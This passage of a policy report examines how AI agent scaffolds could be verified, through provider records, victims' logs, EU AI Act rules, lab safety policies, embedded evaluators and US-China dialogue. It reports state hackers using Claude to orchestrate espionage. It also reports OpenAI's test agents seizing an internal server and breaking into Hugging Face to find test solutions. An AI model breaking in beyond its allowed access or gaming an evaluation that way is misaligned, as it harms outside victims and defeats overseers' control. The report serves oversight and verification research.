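Foreign evaluators cannot run another army's private scaffold, but an agent can leave records while it works. Anyone who rents a model sends every request to the company that runs it, and the company can keep a copy. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to a group it labeled GTG-1002. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how GTG-1002 used Claude to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

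### A spy operation built from common tools

GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to publicly available security-testing programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. It wrote little attack software of its own. Its programmers worked mainly on code that connected these tools to Claude and coordinated several copies of the model.

People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to exploit a weakness that Claude had found. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work but doesn't explain how it calculated this. By time alone, the operator's share in that example would be 3% to 4%.

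Claude also made mistakes. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

Anthropic says only that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it gives two reasons why it thinks a program was in charge. First, at the busiest times the group sent thousands of requests, often several a second, which no person could do. Anthropic initially reported thousands of requests per second and corrected this a day later. Second, the model took in far more text than it wrote, as one would expect if it was sorting stolen data rather than explaining things to a reader. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified the victims and the authorities.

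### What outsiders could check

Several security experts doubted the account. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other people do. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that help other defenders look for the same attacker. Researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* had found that agents could not yet complete such multi-step work without human help. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

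The doubts about what agents can do look weaker now. Ten months after GTG-1002's campaign, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to. However, those models were newer and had reduced safeguards, so the break-in doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90% for 2025.

Beaumont's objection still holds for GTG-1002, because only Anthropic has the records and outsiders have to trust its reading of them. Anthropic has since published more evidence about other groups. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists internet domains and a network address for one fraud operation, and notes that Microsoft had separately described a method used by a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage.

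### What a provider can work out

Satellite images and network monitoring would have revealed almost nothing about GTG-1002's campaign, but Anthropic had records of what passed between the scaffold and the model.

| Record | What the provider can infer | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details, payments, network addresses | Which accounts probably belong together | Who is behind a reseller or a stolen key |
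| Number and timing of requests | Whether a person or a program sends them | What the program is for |
| Amount of text sent and received | Whether the model mostly reads or writes | Whether the customer has a right to the material |
| Text of requests and tool calls | Which tools the scaffold has and what it tries to do | Code on the customer's own machine, and whether reported successes are real |

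Links between accounts can matter more than what any one account does. Anthropic's largest case concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. On the busiest days, nearly 3 million exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. To find accounts that belong to the same network, Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in metadata, the information about a request other than its text.

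The ten engineers in the earlier comparison would be much harder to find. If each of their 100,000 test runs took 50 requests, they would send 5 million requests in three months, or about 56,000 a day. They could spread these over 65 accounts and send no more requests per account than Alibaba did.

Developers reveal more to a model's provider when they use the hosted model to work on the scaffold itself. The group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had agents that rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it. People intervened mainly to revise the instruction files that steered Claude Code. Anthropic could therefore learn how the group was changing its scaffold as well as what the scaffold did. It would have learned much less if the group had edited the files by hand or with another company's model.

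A provider may also see only part of a scaffold. One app studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps, and used other companies' models to suggest short replies and make pictures. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Johan Land's harmless puzzle solver also divided its work among three companies' models, so none of those companies could have seen the whole design from its own records.

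Even a provider with the full text may misjudge which scaffold is dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used a public catalog of attack techniques to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts with low risk scores used more than 30. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, 100, because its scaffold chained the techniques together with little human help, which the catalog has no entry for. Using an agent did not distinguish GTG-1002 either, since 80% of the banned accounts used Claude Code. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous steps.

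### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the victim of an attack was the first to find evidence of it. Monitoring software at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion by connecting several unusual signals in the company's security data. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, apparently with a harness made for security research. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards had failed or an open-weight model.

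The attackers were OpenAI's own agents. While OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, they went looking for the test's solutions on Hugging Face's servers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI's technical report shows how the two companies found this out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue. |
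| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server and shuts the server down. Hacking tests resume on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own systems. |
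| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly. |

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on July 20. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account that OpenAI was examining. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 recoverable actions in the attack (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). It reconstructed them from logs on a machine the agents had used.

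OpenAI ran the agents and owned the network they started from, but it did not connect them to the attack until a week after it ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. The agents also ran without the safeguards and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its products. A rule covering only records of customers' use would not have applied to this case.

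Victims can find evidence of an attack without the provider's cooperation, whoever runs the model. But they find it only after the damage, and only if they notice the attack. When a government uses AI agents to search its own citizens' messages or help design a weapon, there is no outside victim with security logs to compare.

### Private records in a treaty

Anthropic could examine GTG-1002's activity without permission from the state it suspected, and in this respect its records resemble national technical means. But they cover a foreign state only as long as its hackers use an American provider, and each public report of a detection gives them a reason to stop.

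The records belong to companies, which decide what to publish and how much outsiders may examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organization, to analyze the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their 91-page study to July 7 through July 13. That period excludes the June alert and the July 5 shutdown. Treaty inspectors would need the right to set the period themselves and to ask for records from before the first known violation.

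A government that owns or controls a provider could withhold the provider's records, or edit them before inspectors arrive. Comparing the records with the work the provider's chips had done, as Baker and colleagues propose, would not expose a small discrepancy. The provider could also supply true records under a false customer name.

Inspectors can compare evidence from victims with a suspected state's records. If a victim knows when an attack happened and which credentials the attacker took, inspectors can ask a provider for specific records instead of searching all of them. States could exchange such details through a channel for AI incidents like the one that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. But OpenAI had a commercial and legal interest in resolving the Hugging Face case, whereas a state that had ordered an attack would have strong reason to deny it.

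### Checking the customers

Providers have begun to check who some of their customers are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security specialists use Claude for work that attackers also do. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also proposes trusted-user programs for advanced biology, because even an expert's requests often don't reveal whether the work is for a treatment or a weapon. It wants providers to verify customers and their institutions and to keep enough data to detect misuse.

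Hugging Face's experience supports the case for such checks. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked them because the material contained real attack commands. The filters could not tell the victim from the attacker, but a provider that knew its customer could have.

A treaty could require providers to identify anyone who uses a powerful model heavily or for hacking. Providers could then give inspectors a customer's name when a victim's evidence pointed to an account. The check would deter people who cannot easily get false papers, but a state can issue genuine passports and register genuine companies. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax resold access to American models through a service run by a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. In other cases, attackers used keys stolen from legitimate customers, who would have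 passed any identity check. One operator that Anthropic banned in May 2026 regained access within days.

These proposals come from companies that sell access to models and want to keep competitors from copying those models. Identity checks also burden small research groups and people in countries the companies don't serve, many of whom have nothing to do with hacking.

### What the records reveal about everyone else

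The objection to using provider records for verification is that they contain secrets unrelated to a violation. Anthropic found examples when it investigated its Chinese competitors. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model. One customer, whom Anthropic considers probably linked to the Chinese army, had submitted surveillance data about a person. Requests relayed by DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

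These are one company's claims about its rivals, but they illustrate why governments would resist sharing such records. Anthropic welcomes being able to see activities that governments cannot, and suggests that this could support policy and law enforcement. The government whose officials typed the requests would see it as espionage.

Some of Anthropic's evidence against GTG-1002, such as the speed of requests and the ratio of text received to text written, can be collected without reading the text. Inspectors could use such measures to choose which accounts to ask about, and read requests only after finding a second piece of evidence. But a company sorting its own documents at night could produce the same pattern as a spy sorting stolen ones.

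Providers could also limit identity checks and text storage to the most dangerous uses, as Anthropic proposes for biology. This would protect the privacy of ordinary customers, but also of any scaffold developer who tested only on ordinary tasks.

The least intrusive method is the comparison that OpenAI and Hugging Face made. Two states could exchange hashes of stolen credentials and learn only which ones they had in common. This is safe for long random passwords but less safe for ordinary network addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of the older kind and a computer could hash them all to see which ones the other side had submitted. The method can connect an attack to its source, but it can't reveal a scaffold that nobody has used yet.

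### Models without a provider

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on its own chips leaves no records with anyone else. Hugging Face benefited from the same privacy when the commercial filters blocked its investigation and it analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. It noted that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its systems.

A campaign like GTG-1002's would need little hardware. Suppose its scaffold made five requests a second at its busiest, each with 2,000 new tokens for the model to process. The model would then have to process 10,000 tokens a second, which would take about 22 chips at the speed assumed earlier for the ten engineers. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after stopping GTG-1002. The scaffold would not be an obstacle either, since Anthropic says public software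 now reproduces much of what the group built.

Many users, including Chinese developers with capable models of their own, still go to great trouble to use the best hosted models, so providers' records probably still cover a good deal of advanced misuse. But AISI's tests showed that open-weight models catch up at hacking within months. After that, an attacker can get the same ability without a provider, and investigators can search only the victim's logs.

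## Rules that attach to capability: the EU AI Act and evaluators inside laboratories

A verifier who depends on victims' logs learns about a dangerous agent only after it has attacked someone. Some existing rules could reveal such an agent earlier, because they require companies to find out what their AI can do. Suppose a European software firm rents a model that a large developer trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The firm writes a new scaffold without changing the model's weights, and the agent's success rate on a set of difficult tasks rises from 20% to 50%, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine search.

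### The European Union's thresholds

Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), an AI system is a model together with further components, such as a user interface. The firm's agent is a system, but the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI fall on the developers of models with "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

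A scaffold can't move a model above this threshold because it adds no training compute. The model in the example is already above it. If the developer had used only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, the model would have been below the threshold with either scaffold, although the second agent solves more than twice as many tasks as the first.

The firm might instead count as the provider of a modified model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set out when someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties:

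compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, so the firm's scaffold counts as zero. Even if the Commission counted the inference used to test a scaffold, the projects described earlier would fall far short of the threshold.

| Change to the model or its scaffold | Compute | Share of the 10²⁵ FLOP needed |
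|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine search, counting its inference | At most 3.2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.3% |
| Ten engineers testing for three months, counting their inference | At most 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 4% |
| Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3% |

The last row uses 1%, which Davidson and colleagues gave as a typical ceiling for fine-tuning, and shows that the rule also misses changes to the weights. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet its criterion at first, but expected more to do so as developers spent more compute on them.

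A compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the figure before training ends and nobody has to agree on a test. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for the stricter rules, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". A powerful scaffold could therefore count as a reason to designate a smaller model, provided the Commission knew about it. The Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which are the ones an arms-control verifier would worry about most.

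### The Code of Practice

For models above the Act's threshold, the rules that come closest to covering scaffolds are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined.

Signatories of the code promise to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art elicitation, for example through scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and the amount of inference. Testers must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, and must also match how people are likely to use the model, including with equivalent scaffolds. This is a sensible answer to the problem that a test gives only a lower bound on capability, but the developer can match only the scaffolds it knows or can imagine.

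The code also requires a signatory to update its report on a model after release if it has reason to believe that its original case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because the model has gained access to additional tools or more inference compute, or because other software uses it differently. The signatory must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also run lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which it can define by training compute, inference compute or time.

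If the model's developer had written the new scaffold for its own coding agent, it would have to decide whether the improvement was large enough to undermine its earlier assessment. The code places no such duty on the European firm. The developer might learn of the firm's scaffold from customers, published research or its own usage records, and would then have to consider it. If the firm did not disclose the scaffold and tested it only on harmless-looking tasks, the developer would probably miss it.

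Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawyers could argue about whether "source code" includes the scaffold of a developer's own agent, since Article 92 concerns models.

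It is unclear whether the Commission has used this power yet. The Act obliges it to protect trade secrets, so outsiders might learn little about an evaluation under way. The power would help a verifier most if the Commission tried scaffolds that the developer had not tried. The power also covers foreign companies that sell in Europe. This puts the Commission in a stronger position than the American and British officials who tested Chinese models, who had to work with whatever the developers had made available.

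### Retests on a calendar

Before the European code existed, some AI companies had tried to write a rule for gradual improvements. Their policies required new safety tests after a set amount of growth in "effective compute" or a set amount of time. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training algorithms, so it resembles the compute-equivalent gain but leaves out most of what people add to a model after training. The time trigger was meant to cover those additions.

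| Policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) | 4 times the effective compute | Every 3 months, for progress in fine-tuning and tools |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) | 6 times the effective compute | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2 (2024) | 4 times the effective compute | After 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods |

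Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no metric for measuring the effect of these improvements more precisely. Scaffolds present the same difficulty.

If a rule required tests every six months, they would detect a scaffold improvement three months late on average, assuming it came at a random time between tests. In six months a team could finish 13 two-week searches like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The testers would also need the new scaffold. Anthropic's own staff would have the latest Claude Code, but not a scaffold that a customer had kept private.

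OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is triggered by events instead of dates. It covers any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It also covers changes to an existing model, such as significant new features, that make an earlier safety report no longer applicable. Event triggers suit scaffolds better than fixed dates do, but they depend on staff recognizing when a small edit is significant.

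In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its six-month rule with a commitment, in version 3.0 of its policy, to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes its models' abilities, the threats they pose and the safeguards in place. Anthropic can consider a better scaffold in these reports, but the policy no longer specifies how much accumulated improvement requires a new test.

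### Outside evaluators at work in the laboratory

Under all these policies, a company judges its own compliance. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

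Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. According to Apollo, such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo focuses mainly on monitoring and company rules, but its argument also applies to scaffolds.

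The White House took up part of the idea on September 29, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article that appears in Formosa Deportiva, quotes the accord's call for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord left open who would pay the auditors, how much access they would get and to whom they would report.

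OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessment of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor of controls checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. If those procedures don't require a test after the scaffold changes, the auditor could criticize the omission but might never measure what capability the new scaffold added.

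Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Under the terms described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). But bank examiners work for a government, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement.

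Anthropic gives other evaluators less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

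OpenAI took longer. In the weeks after Altman's promise, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to the CNBC article. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organizations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it studies | Terms |
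|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
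| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the evaluators are well chosen and the work is valuable, but that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment.

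### What a resident evaluator would see of scaffold work

Unlike the treaty inspectors discussed earlier, evaluators inside a company don't have to find a hidden team, because they can work beside the people who write the company's scaffolds. Anthropic's list of what is off limits to METR includes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, but not scaffolds. METR's staff could in principle run an old and a new version of Claude Code with the same model and measure the difference.

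However, the ban on customer data covers the records through which Anthropic discovered GTG-1002's espionage campaign, so METR could study the company's own scaffolds but not those of its customers. METR could not see the European firm in the example.

At OpenAI, the assessors can receive source code and other internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs". None of the four assignments is to measure how much a scaffold adds to a model's capability. METR's comes closest, because its staff may run their own elicitation experiments, but only on versions of the model from one training run. METR had proposed broader access in October. It wanted evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

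Access to employees may matter more for scaffolds than for training runs. A large run leaves logs, saved versions of the model and a big computing bill, while a decision to preserve a model's reasoning between steps might leave only a few lines of code and a Slack conversation. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, the team can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

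Evaluators also have limited time. The METR and Redwood researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A company that changes its scaffold several times a day would quickly produce more versions than a team of six could test.

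On November 5, METR published its first results from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

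If that is right, it weakens any rule that requires retesting at fixed intervals. At twice the speed, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before, with a range of about 8 to 18 months. The estimate doesn't separate scaffolds from training, so we can't tell from it how much of the extra progress would come from software around an unchanged model.

METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checked Anthropic against its own policy. METR agreed that the models the company had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for the automation of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had been reached by the time of the report. Because such a threshold concerns how much work AI does, a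 better scaffold would in principle count toward it as readily as a better model.

The public can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they rested on redacted evidence. Baker and colleagues' plan for treaty inspectors, who might take no more than a yes or no out of a secure room, would work similarly. But a foreign government would have to trust evaluators chosen by a rival's companies.

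### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to need a verifiable agreement, have only begun to talk about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held a first dialogue during trade negotiations in September 2026. After President Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House later that month, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The talks are named the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue in the American account and the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in the Chinese one. Both accounts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round in or by November, and a separate channel for communication about incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions limits on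 AI or ways to check them.

The governments did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify, or what information they would share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

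An incident channel covers a break-in whether a new model or a new scaffold caused it. But like a victim's logs, it helps only after something has gone wrong, and a government that had ordered an attack would have little reason to use it.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described American plans for the next stage of the AI dialogue with China. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi again. It is unclear what the talks there produced on AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already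 be close to the most that US-China relations allowed.

Bessent's remark is the closest either government has come in these public accounts to discussing checks on capability instead of compute. It concerns each country's tests of its own models, and sharing methods would not give either side a right to test the other's systems. Sharing could still make the two countries' results easier to compare, for instance if both used the same tasks and token budgets. They would probably hold back their most effective methods for dangerous tasks, because an elicitation method that makes an agent better at hacking is a scaffold the other side could use.
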